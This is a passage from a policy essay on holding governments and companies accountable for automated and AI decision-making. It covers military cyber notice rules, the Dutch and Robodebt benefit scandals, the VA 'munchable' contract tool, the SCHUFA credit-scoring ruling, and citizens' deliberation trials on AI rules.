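But their account omits two provisions of Title 10 that narrow the gap. Section 395 requires written notice within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation, which broadly means one that targets a country the United States is not openly fighting and carries a substantial risk of side effects or retaliation. Section 396 sets the same deadline when the Pentagon uses a cyber capability as a weapon. Both periods start after the operation, and neither section requires a public summary or gives the committees a right to question the reviewers. Even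 so, Congress would only have to start the existing 48-hour period at authorisation and add the closed-session questioning, which is a smaller change than Malik and colleagues propose.

An earlier start would still not guarantee review in advance. Malik and colleagues object that no legislature has ever reviewed the authorisation of an autonomous cyber weapon before the weapon acted, though outsiders would be unlikely to know about a secret review. Under their rule, a program that needs only an hour could finish three days before the committee hears of it. The notice would make it possible to hold somebody to account, but it would prevent an attack only if officials acted more carefully because they expected questions.

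The historical cases give the proposal little support. Malik and colleagues examine three cyber operations: Stuxnet, the US-Israeli sabotage of Iranian nuclear equipment; NotPetya, a Russian attack that caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries; and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US infrastructure. They find no legislative review of any of the three operations. But neither Russia nor China has a parliament that could use such a notice against its government, so only Stuxnet is relevant to the proposal.

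#### Whether legislators would use it

The executive could also avoid the duty altogether. In the basic design, notice is due only once the state has confirmed internally who is responsible for the deployment, so an official could withhold that confirmation indefinitely. Malik and colleagues recognise this weakness and would tie the duty to the authorisation, which must come before any use of the system.

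A harder problem is that legislators gain little from inspecting. In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished between "police patrols", in which legislators look for wrongdoing, and "fire alarms", in which they wait for harmed citizens or interest groups to complain. Legislators prefer alarms because patrols take time and mostly find nothing. Secret work appeals to them even less, because a member who spends a week questioning engineers in a closed room can't tell voters about it.

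Malik and colleagues reply that the notice combines the two. Its arrival works as the alarm, and members then have one dated decision to examine instead of an entire department. They admit that nobody has tested this in classified oversight. Their argument may hold while notices are rare. But a complaint from an injured person is evidence that something may have gone wrong, whereas a notice sent for every deployment shows only that a deployment has happened. If there were 200 notices a year, members would need staff with security clearance and technical skills to pick out the five that deserved a hearing.

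Congress's recent record suggests this attention is scarce. The fiscal 2026 act ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026, but gave it no staff or budget. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that the committee existed, though the Pentagon had no duty to announce it. Senator Jim Banks had at least asked for a briefing in March. Basumallik and colleagues argue that sustained interest from one or a few members can keep such a body from becoming a formality. This suggests that Congress should assign oversight of the committee to named members with their own technical staff.

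The 72-hour notice would also need a different trigger to cover the AI that shapes most military decisions. A cyber weapon has an authorisation date, but a decision-support system such as Maven runs for years while its models, data and thresholds change. The duty to notify could apply when a force first uses such a system in a campaign, and again whenever someone replaces the model or lowers the standard for putting a target on the list. A committee would then learn of a configuration choice while it was still affecting who might be attacked.

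## Who answers when AI shapes decisions about benefits, credit and public money?

Parliaments, courts and journalists can examine a benefits system far more easily than a cyber weapon, because governments do not classify the rules of a childcare benefit. Even so, the Dutch and Australian governments together wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, and kept doing so for years after the first complaints. In both countries the state had largely designed the system, so it could not blame a vendor's secrecy for the delay in stopping.

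### Two scandals made by the state

Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. It stopped their payments and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over a small mistake (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). One couple had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the wife earned. When they fell behind, their fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two young daughters into care (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024).

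Software only helped to choose whom to investigate, while the demand for full repayment came from the law and from how officials and judges read it. A model gave each application a risk score, and staff examined the ones it marked as risky. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant held Dutch nationality, and later fined the tax office €2.75 million over its use of nationality data. Parliament's first inquiry found that dual nationality was also a reason for suspicion, according to NL Times (2020).

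The Dutch House of Representatives held a second inquiry into how this could have happened. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and justice", 2024), blames all three branches of government: the cabinet drafted poor laws, parliament passed them, and the administrative courts ignored results they knew were devastating. Agencies also had to justify their anti-fraud work with business cases that counted the money they would recover, so they had a reason to look for fraud "even where none existed". In the fraud-threshold example, an agency funded this way would favour the low threshold, because it profits whenever an honest person repays.

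The committee criticized its own parliament just as harshly. MPs and journalists had pushed for tougher treatment of fraud, and MPs then failed to repair the laws they had passed. The House had the power to stop the policy, but for years most of its members wanted it to go further. This suggests that parliamentary control is not enough by itself to protect people.

The third government of Mark Rutte resigned over the first inquiry's findings in January 2021, but two months later voters again made his party the largest in parliament. Redress has gone badly. The official summary of the second inquiry gives no number of victims, and in February 2024 Dutch News published two figures for the children removed from affected families, over 1,600 and 3,104. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, June 2026) reports on a newspaper investigation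 based on seven insiders and internal documents. The investigation found that the finance ministry had paid €30,000 or more to at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. Better records of why staff had pursued each family might have prevented some of that confusion.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation and no AI. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. The Department of Human Services took each person's yearly income from tax records and divided it by 26, as the technology magazine Information Age explains. If the result didn't match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

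Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting no income. The system averages her A$26,000 over the whole year and counts A$1,000 as unreported income in each fortnight she was on benefits. But she owes nothing. Australian law assessed benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so a yearly average could not prove a debt.

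The department developed the Robodebt scheme itself and used it to pursue overpayments going back to 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Information Age puts the number of people who received debt notices higher, at 526,000.

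Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. In 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. The tribunal did not publish those decisions, and the department neither appealed nor changed its method. By accepting its losses in individual cases, the department avoided a ruling that would have applied to everyone. The practice ended only after a case reached the Federal Court.

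The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports. The commission criticised several officials and former ministers, including Scott Morrison, who rejected its findings, and put its recommendations for legal action against individuals in a sealed chapter. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. Taxpayers paid most of the bill. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

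Both countries eventually achieved accountability as Bovens defines it. Ministers and officials explained themselves to a forum that could question them, and some faced consequences. This took a change of government in Australia and two inquiries in the Netherlands, and by then most of the harm was years old.

### The instructions that marked veterans' contracts

In February 2025 President Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and almost 1,200 clinics, the job went to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran. He started on 17 March and finished the first version of a tool for the review on his second day, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica,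 which obtained the code.

The tool sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, to an OpenAI language model. The model first extracted details such as the contract's value, then decided in a second pass whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. Its standing instructions, written in ordinary English, were to spare work that directly supported patient care and to flag services that VA staff could easily do themselves, diversity programmes and various "soft services". It was also instructed to consider whether the price was reasonable, though it had no information about normal prices.

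The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". ProPublica reviewed its instructions with outside experts and found that nearly every justification mentioned direct patient care, and a third included the claim that staff could do the work in-house. The tool flagged internet service for VA offices because it was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely, although the model had failed to extract any information about that contract. The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

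Some of these were technical mistakes. The correct values were in a public database, and a newer model could have read whole contracts. But even a perfect model would have had to apply the instructions, which were a spending policy. Under them, a nurse's time ranked above the network that carries a patient's records, and in-house work was preferred even though the VA had a hiring freeze and aimed to cut about 80,000 jobs. If an official had put the same tests into a budget circular, members of Congress could have asked why a hospital should treat its safety equipment as expendable. Instead, one engineer wrote most of the tests in a few days, with some help from colleagues at DOGE.

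ProPublica found that the later clarifications based on past errors all dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought one set was probably added after a DOGE colleague complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. Nobody seems to have made a similar correction to keep the model from flagging contracts that the hospitals needed.

The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the exercise as a "commonsense precedent" and said that VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed contracts several times before the department cancelled or reduced any. He added that the VA would not cancel services to veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan. Lavingia said that no contract ended without human review, that staff had corrected the wrong values, and that he would never recommend running his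 code and simply following its output.

That reply has some merit, because the evidence does not show how many cancellations the tool caused. VA officials said they had ended nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica matched at least two dozen of them to the tool's list. Staff might have cancelled some of those without it. The review itself is harder to defend. Many people inside the VA told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round, before Lavingia arrived, one employee had a few hours to justify keeping a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters.

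Democrats in Congress asked the department for details of the cancelled contracts without success, and two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Angus King, asked the VA's inspector general to investigate. But Lavingia had put a version of the code online in March with Musk's approval. Contractors then wrote to ask him how to keep their contracts or why they had lost them. DOGE dismissed him after he gave a magazine an interview about his work.

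His openness shows that this kind of scrutiny is practical. Legislators can't interpret a language model's weights, but anyone who can read a contract can read a page of instructions. A committee that asked for every standing instruction an agency uses in spending decisions could start reviewing them the day they arrived.

### When a score is the decision

The VA argued that people, not software, made the decision. The EU Court of Justice has ruled on when a similar argument fails, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people.

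In the EU Court of Justice case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held. It told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to list the factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

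The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. On whether the scores had significant effects, the court relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. It concluded that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score already counts as the decision.

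The judges also explained that otherwise the applicant would have a right to an explanation but nobody to provide it. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. The second exception lets legislatures authorise a type of scoring and attach conditions. Germany has done this with a new section of its data protection act, in force since 20 November 2026.

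The ruling leaves open how strong the reliance must be. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges took the phrase "almost all cases" from the German court's description, so they did not have to decide about a bank that follows the score 70% of the time. Hamburg's data protection authority has argued that the reasoning matters for AI as well, because AI systems often prepare decisions that people then take (summarised in DataGuidance's *Hamburg*). On that view, a caseworker's signature would not make a decision human if caseworkers almost always follow the software. A court applying the test to a public body would need to know how often its officials depart from the software, and few agencies publish that figure. The design of the process also matters. DWP's reviewers never see the fraud model's score, so the score determines who waits for a review but can hardly determine the review's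 result.

People still struggle to use the ruling. A court in Wiesbaden later held that SCHUFA had to explain the factors behind one consumer's score of 85.96%, as PPC Land reports. But on 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside four judgments against the agency and sent the cases back to Dresden. Under the new rule, as Hesse (2026) explains in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, a consumer can demand the fuller explanation only if the score is linked to an adverse decision about a contract. However, the consumer no longer has to prove what happened inside the bank, because courts will presume that the score was decisive if a company received it and turned the person down at around the same time.

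In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, the lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption because banks and SCHUFA used to send rejected applicants back and forth. She objects that people may now see the calculation only after they have lost the loan or the flat, which turns a tool of democratic control into one for limiting damage. Her complaint is fair, but the right was always a weak tool for democratic control because it covers one person's case and not the settings that apply to everyone.

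### What agencies must do now

Europe, Britain and the United States have each written rules requiring public bodies to review an AI system before or while they use it. The rules differ in who is informed and in what happens to an agency that ignores them.

| | EU AI Act | UK algorithmic transparency records | White House budget office memo, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic uses covered | AI that assesses eligibility for public benefits, or people's creditworthiness | Tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or deal with the public directly | AI that is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects, including on access to credit or public services |
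| Required before use | An assessment of the effects on fundamental rights | No assessment | Testing and an impact assessment |
| What the affected person gets | Notice, and an explanation on request | Nothing individual | Human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
| What the public sees | An entry in an EU database | The record | A yearly list of uses, and summaries of waivers |
| Force | Law, from 2 December 2027 | Government policy | A budget office instruction to agencies, which a later memo can replace |

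The EU's impact assessment comes closest to deliberation about a configuration before it affects anybody. A public body must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee it and how people can complain. Lenders that use AI to score customers have the same duty. But the public body sends its results to a regulator and need not consult the groups it has listed. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

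These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to December 2027 for benefits and credit. The delay gives regulators time to finish the technical standards that companies must follow. It also lets a European benefits office introduce a model without the assessment for another year, though the GDPR still applies.

The Act would have helped little in either scandal. It does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so Robodebt's division by 26 would fall outside it. It would probably have covered the Dutch model, and an assessment might have exposed the model's use of nationality, but not the law that made a parent repay everything. Rules written only for AI will miss the harm that simpler software can do. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* describes a broader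 approach, the Australian royal commission's recommendation of a body to monitor automated government decisions, whatever the technology.

Britain made its transparency records compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. Almost a year later, the public register held only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. Departments have since added more, including DWP's partial record of its fraud model. The requirement is a policy, not a statute, so a department breaks no law if it publishes late or leaves the important boxes empty.

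Tax officials have been reluctant to disclose even whether they use AI. Thomas Elsbury, a British tax adviser, asked the tax authority, HMRC, whether it was using language models to check claims for research tax relief, as he suspected. HMRC would neither confirm nor deny it. In August 2025 a tribunal ordered HMRC to answer, partly because the refusal could damage taxpayers' trust. It had taken Elsbury about 20 months to establish his right to an answer. A published record of HMRC's AI use would have made his request unnecessary.

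The US memo's written rules are stricter. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply its minimum practices to AI it classes as high-impact, and they must stop using systems that do not comply. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a practice, and the agency decides whether the rules apply by judging whether the software is a principal basis for its decisions. The VA could have argued that its contracting staff were the basis and that Lavingia's tool only sorted a list. The memo came out a few weeks after he wrote the tool, so nobody had to test that argument.

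### Government by vendor interface

In *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, James Goodwin and Salem (2026), both at the Center for Progressive Reform, a US think tank, argue that such dependence changes how a state governs. An API is the connection through which an agency's software sends text to a vendor's model and receives an answer. Goodwin and Salem reason that agencies buy these models as general "intelligence", which tempts them to hand over more and more decisions. How the tool is configured then becomes the key question, and officials settle it mostly through procurement, without the public comment that a formal regulation requires and with little involvement from career civil servants.

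The VA case supports the first step of this argument. Lavingia used an older model because the VA already had a contract for it. A general text service the department had bought earlier became a tool for cutting its budget, without a new purchase that someone could have objected to. A conventional program, such as one for scheduling appointments, could not have been repurposed this way.

The agency also outsourced some of its reasoning to the model. Lavingia's instructions did not define "core medical/benefits", a "necessary consultant" or diversity work, so the model supplied the meanings. Another vendor's model, or the next version of the same one, might have interpreted the terms differently and produced a different list. The VA had no written standard for judging which list was right. It could have done most of this reasoning itself with little effort, by defining the terms and having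 its contracting staff first mark a few hundred contracts for comparison.

The claim that AI displaces public rule-making is weaker here. Mulligan and Bamberger's account of procurement implies that US agencies could already cancel contracts without public comment, and a minister's adviser with a spreadsheet could have drawn up a list just as privately. But AI changed the scale of the review. Lavingia said that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days, and that even with code it was "not really possible". Without AI, the administration would have had to allow more time or choose a smaller target, and either would have left more room for argument.

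Credit scoring offers better evidence of what happens when an outside supplier changes its reasoning. SCHUFA began moving to a new score in spring 2026. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a study by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), reports that consumers then complained of much worse ratings although neither their finances nor their habits had changed. One said the old system had raised their rating a day before the new one lowered it. Others lost points for moving house or switching to a cheaper supplier. vzbv chose striking cases and cannot tell how common they are, and SCHUFA has said old and new scores are not directly comparable. Still, a private company changed the standard thousands of businesses use to judge nearly every adult in Germany, and the change could take effect without those businesses deciding anything.

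Goodwin and Salem put most of their hope in career officials. They want Congress to bar contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and in the longer run to pay for civil servants who can build the government's own tools. Experienced staff would have known what a ceiling lift was for. Officials also gave warnings in both older scandals. Dutch civil servants objected, and the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists public servants among those whose concerns ministers dismissed or ignored. But career officials also developed Robodebt. Their department owned the system, could read all of its code and could change it without a vendor's permission, yet kept sending out the debts for almost three years after the public criticism began.

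## Can citizens deliberate on how AI systems should behave?

Career officials developed Robodebt, and for years most members of the Dutch parliament wanted tougher action against benefit fraud. Few people in either group were likely to receive a wrongful demand for money. A mini-public is a group of citizens, chosen by lot to reflect the population, who hear evidence and deliberate before making recommendations. Convening one before a system goes live can bring in people who might receive such a demand. Since 2023, AI companies and researchers have asked several thousand people how AI should behave, though many participants voted or ranked answers without discussing the question with anyone.

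### How a mini-public works

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes using groups of people chosen by lottery for decisions about personal data. It explains that organisers invite a random sample of the population, then draw the members by lottery from those who accept. Organisers usually weight the lottery so that the group matches the population in age, sex and similar traits. People with spare time or strong views are more likely to accept, and the weighting can't fully correct for this.

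Suppose a benefits agency asks 100 people to consider the fraud threshold from the earlier example. If one adult in ten has claimed the benefit, about ten members will have done so. Over several weekends they hear from investigators, claimants' advisers and statisticians who disagree with one another. They then talk in small groups, where a facilitator makes sure that everyone speaks. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a Google DeepMind study (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), cites research that found speaking time in human groups is often very uneven between men and women and between people of different status. The members might recommend that the agency flag no more than two honest claimants for every fraud it catches. That would rule out Setting A, which flags more than five, and permit Setting B, which flags fewer than one.

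In Brussels, about 65 residents were due to meet in autumn 2026 to advise the regional government on digital policy. A panel of outside experts was to check the quality of the information and the process (Hannaert, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, 2026).

The value of the exercise depends largely on what the authority does next. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) sets conditions under which citizens' work can give a rule public authority. The group must credibly represent the population, its materials and proceedings must be open to review, and the institution that convened it must either adopt the recommendations or justify departing from them. Otherwise, he argues, people will see the process as merely ceremonial.

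Opinion polls are cheaper, but they give only broad indications of what people think of a proposal, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*. Suppose a pollster asks whether AI should be allowed to kill without human approval. Someone who quickly answers "no" might still accept a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, or even an automated attack on a crewed aircraft about to bomb a city. The poll records only their first reaction, whereas in a mini-public they would hear about these cases, have to say what distinguishes them, and perhaps change their mind.

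### The trials and their effects

In the best-documented trial, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 US adults to write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules they thought training could not put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

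The researchers chose statements for the constitution using a formula that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.475. The lowest score among the statements included was about 0.72, so even a statement that everyone in one group supported needed support from about 72% of the other.

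*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose would govern everybody. The formula partly answers that objection, because a large group could not outvote a smaller one. But it protects only the groups the software detects. If benefit claimants were spread evenly across both groups, the other members could outvote them in each. The formula also discards the statements on which the groups disagree, which may be the ones that most need a decision.

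The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The two texts shared about half their concepts, but the public's version put more weight on impartiality and access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other model at language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

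Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. This is a serious gap for a government, because setting a fraud threshold means weighing catching fraud against sparing honest people, and almost everyone supports both. Since participants voted on one another's statements without discussing them, the trial was closer to a poll whose respondents wrote the questions than to a mini-public.

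The trial had little visible effect on Anthropic's products. The company credited it with one principle, on disability rights, in the 2024 constitution for Claude 3. The much longer constitution of January 2026 does not mention the trial, as Abiri (2026) complains in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Askell and Carlsmith list several Claude models among the 2026 constitution's authors and thank outside reviewers.

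OpenAI paid outside teams in 2023 to experiment with democratic input, and later ran its own trial. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

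OpenAI's researchers, partly using AI, turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, so the trial changed the rules for models in wide use. But OpenAI chose the prompts, made rules harder to change the higher they stood in its chain of command, and did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It argued that more consequential changes needed further deliberation and expert input, because people judging single answers had not considered dangers such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. This is a reasonable objection to having people rank answers alone, but a mini-public would let participants hear about those dangers before they choose.

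Meta's forums with Stanford University came closer to that. They used Deliberative Polling, which surveys people before and after they discuss an issue using balanced briefing materials. The forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants, according to Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law. Tech Policy Press reports in *Let the Public Govern AI* that people in these forums accepted many uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed.

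In November 2025, Meta and five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, joined a forum of 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for complex medical and financial ones. They were more willing to let an agent act on its own if they could require their own final approval. Meta does not name any product that a company changed because of these findings. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute has announced a larger forum for 2026.

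Some deliberations have concerned public policy. Taiwan held a deliberative poll on using AI to make information more reliable, and Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI during its EU presidency in 2024. In October 2025 Stanford organised *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* about a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, including in work, health care and housing. Participants, 202 from across the country and 52 from Colorado, discussed consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that build and use these systems. Stanford compared their answers with those of 340 people in control groups, which helps separate the effect of deliberating from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway.

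This comes close to the questions that government scoring systems raise. But a university, not Colorado's legislature, convened the poll, and OpenAI's reviewers had the final say over OpenAI's changes. Abiri asks for an institution with a duty to adopt participants' recommendations or explain why not, and neither arrangement provided one.

### Agreement is not yet a decision

Facilitated discussion is expensive, so researchers have tried using AI for part of the work. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that in good deliberation the better argument prevails over bargaining power. In the 2024 study by Tessler and colleagues, participants gave the system their opinions, and it drafted candidate statements for the whole group, then revised them in response to participants' criticisms. Anthis and colleagues note that participants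 often preferred the results to statements by human mediators.

People may like a statement's wording without having settled what anyone should do. Everybody might like "The agency should pursue fraud firmly while treating honest claimants fairly", which would fit both Setting A and Setting B. To choose between the settings, the group has to accept a drawback, and its members may no longer agree.

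Anthis and colleagues ran into a similar problem with AI agents that represented invented people. The agents wrote rules for swarms of AI systems in 1,000 discussions, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The outcomes varied more when the researchers then had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. The agents were language models, which may agree more readily than people do. Still, organisers of a real mini-public could ask participants for a number or a choice between two settings as well as a statement of values.

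The team then tested whether such agents could represent real people. An agent interviewed each of 746 participants, then argued for that person in a discussion with other agents. Participants also tried joining the discussion themselves and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. They liked taking part directly best and the single AI least. Being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap between those two methods in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But even when participants joined the discussion themselves, the other speakers were AI agents, so the experiment does not show how any of these methods compares with a discussion among people.

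AI agents would let people contribute to far more decisions than they could in person, and *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform that already works this way. But agents also create new inequalities. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions about budgets, Anthis and colleagues found that people got closer to the result they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those running on four rival models. A government that used agents to reduce vendors' control over public decisions could therefore give a vendor's model influence over whose views prevail.

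### From consultation to authority

Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that holding individual officials or designers to account is necessary but cannot address some of the harm. Kentucky withdrew an error-prone fraud-detection system, but social workers had already lost skills and much of their work remained automated. No single decision caused these changes, so no claimant could have reversed them on appeal. He concludes that the public should help decide beforehand where AI should be used and for what purposes.

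He proposes a national citizens' assembly to set general purposes and values, followed by a body that meets at intervals. Other assemblies would make rules for particular fields. One on care for the elderly might include older people, carers, care home managers and some representatives of the companies that supply the AI. Citizens would mainly decide which uses to permit, and sometimes how a workplace may use a system. He argues that the results should be binding, because otherwise participation can become a cynical way of disposing of people's concerns.

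*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes that each country write a constitution for AI and require, or strongly encourage, developers to train all powerful models used there on that constitution. The public would first learn about the subject and then submit ideas through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and representatives of interested groups would draft the text in private so that they could bargain candidly. The public or an elected body would then vote on the draft. Special courts would hear complaints that an AI system had violated the constitution, and developers could use the courts' published rulings as examples when training later models.

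This would address Abiri's objection that Anthropic both writes its model's constitution and gives its own judgement the highest authority. But the most important drafting would happen in private, and voters could only accept or reject the whole text. The proposal also assumes that training reliably makes a model follow its constitution, which Abiri himself calls unproven. Even a perfectly obedient model would need more than general principles to choose a fraud threshold. Bogiatzis-Gibbons's assemblies for particular fields seem better suited to setting thresholds and permitted uses, leaving a constitution to govern how a language model treats people in general.

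A national constitution might also not cover the models that matter most in war. Abiri points out that Anthropic told *TIME* magazine that the models it supplies to the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution as its public ones. A legislature that adopted Abiri's plan would therefore have to state whether the constitution covered military models.

The law of war provides a separate reason to deliberate about military AI. Soldiers must refuse orders that they know to be unlawful or that are obviously unlawful. When software recommends the target, they need to understand the basis for the recommendation and be used to questioning it. Training and debate in peacetime could build that habit, and a democracy can allow such debate more easily than a dictatorship. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt has proposed that anyone who bases decisions on machine learning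 should have to explore other ways of modelling the same event. Developers of targeting software, for example, might have to supply at least one alternative model. One model might classify a man digging beside a road at night as planting a bomb, and the other might classify him as repairing an irrigation channel. Officers, lawyers and people who know the area could then debate which signs led to the different classifications.

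This argument is more philosophical than empirical, since nobody has shown that soldiers who debate their software refuse more unlawful orders. Armed forces also depend on discipline, and an officer under fire can't stop to hold a discussion. The debate would have to happen during design, testing and training, when questioning the software does little harm.

### Expertise, the agenda and the mandate

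Critics doubt that randomly chosen people can understand AI well enough to govern it. The 2023 trial gives them some support, because after problems with the data in a pilot, Huang and colleagues excluded anyone who had never read or talked about generative AI. But those participants filled in an online form, whereas members of a mini-public have days to learn and can question experts. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests that an expert secretariat from several disciplines could help them, or that experts could face adversarial questioning about the values and interests behind their research. To decide how many honest people a model may wrongly flag, citizens need to see the trade-off, which a table of six rows can show, but they do not need to understand how the model calculates a score.

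The power to set the agenda is harder to take away from companies. The 2025 industry forum asked how people should use AI agents and where they see the most value in them, which left little room to ask whether companies should release such agents at all. OpenAI selected its prompts in advance. Participants using Polis could write their own statements, but the researchers decided which ones to remove. A company can also publicise the findings that suit it and quietly drop the rest.

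An independent convenor would reduce this problem. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang call for a global citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and national governments, on how fast the most powerful AI should develop. They compare the AI race to a hunt in which everyone would prefer to catch a stag together, but each hunter chases a hare for fear that the others will leave first. Rivals would hold back if they trusted one another to do the same. That trust requires inspectors who can verify what each company is doing and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators whom the companies choose themselves cannot fully reassure a rival government. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign launched in 2026, also aims to put citizens' deliberation at the centre of international AI governance.

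For a benefits system, the convenor could be a parliament or its audit office. The agency that runs the software should not write the question, because its own interests could shape the wording. Dutch agencies, for example, had to justify their anti-fraud work by the money it recovered. An agency in that position might ask citizens how to catch more fraud and not mention wrongful accusations. Members of the mini-public should also be able to add questions and call their own witnesses.

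A company may ignore the citizens' recommendations, however well the organisers framed the question. When a state is the buyer, it can prevent this by writing the recommended limits into the contract. It has less influence over a general model that a company sells to millions of other customers. Changing that model's training would probably take legislation of the kind Abiri proposes.

The objection about mandate is partly statistical. Stanford's deliberation had 52 participants from Colorado. Even if they had been a perfect random sample, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. A vote of 29 to 23 would therefore be weak evidence of what most people in Colorado would conclude after the same discussion, while a vote of 45 to 7 would be good evidence. *From Clicks to Consensus* notes that mini-publics often reach high levels of agreement, but organisers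 should publish the votes so that readers can tell a consensus from a narrow majority.

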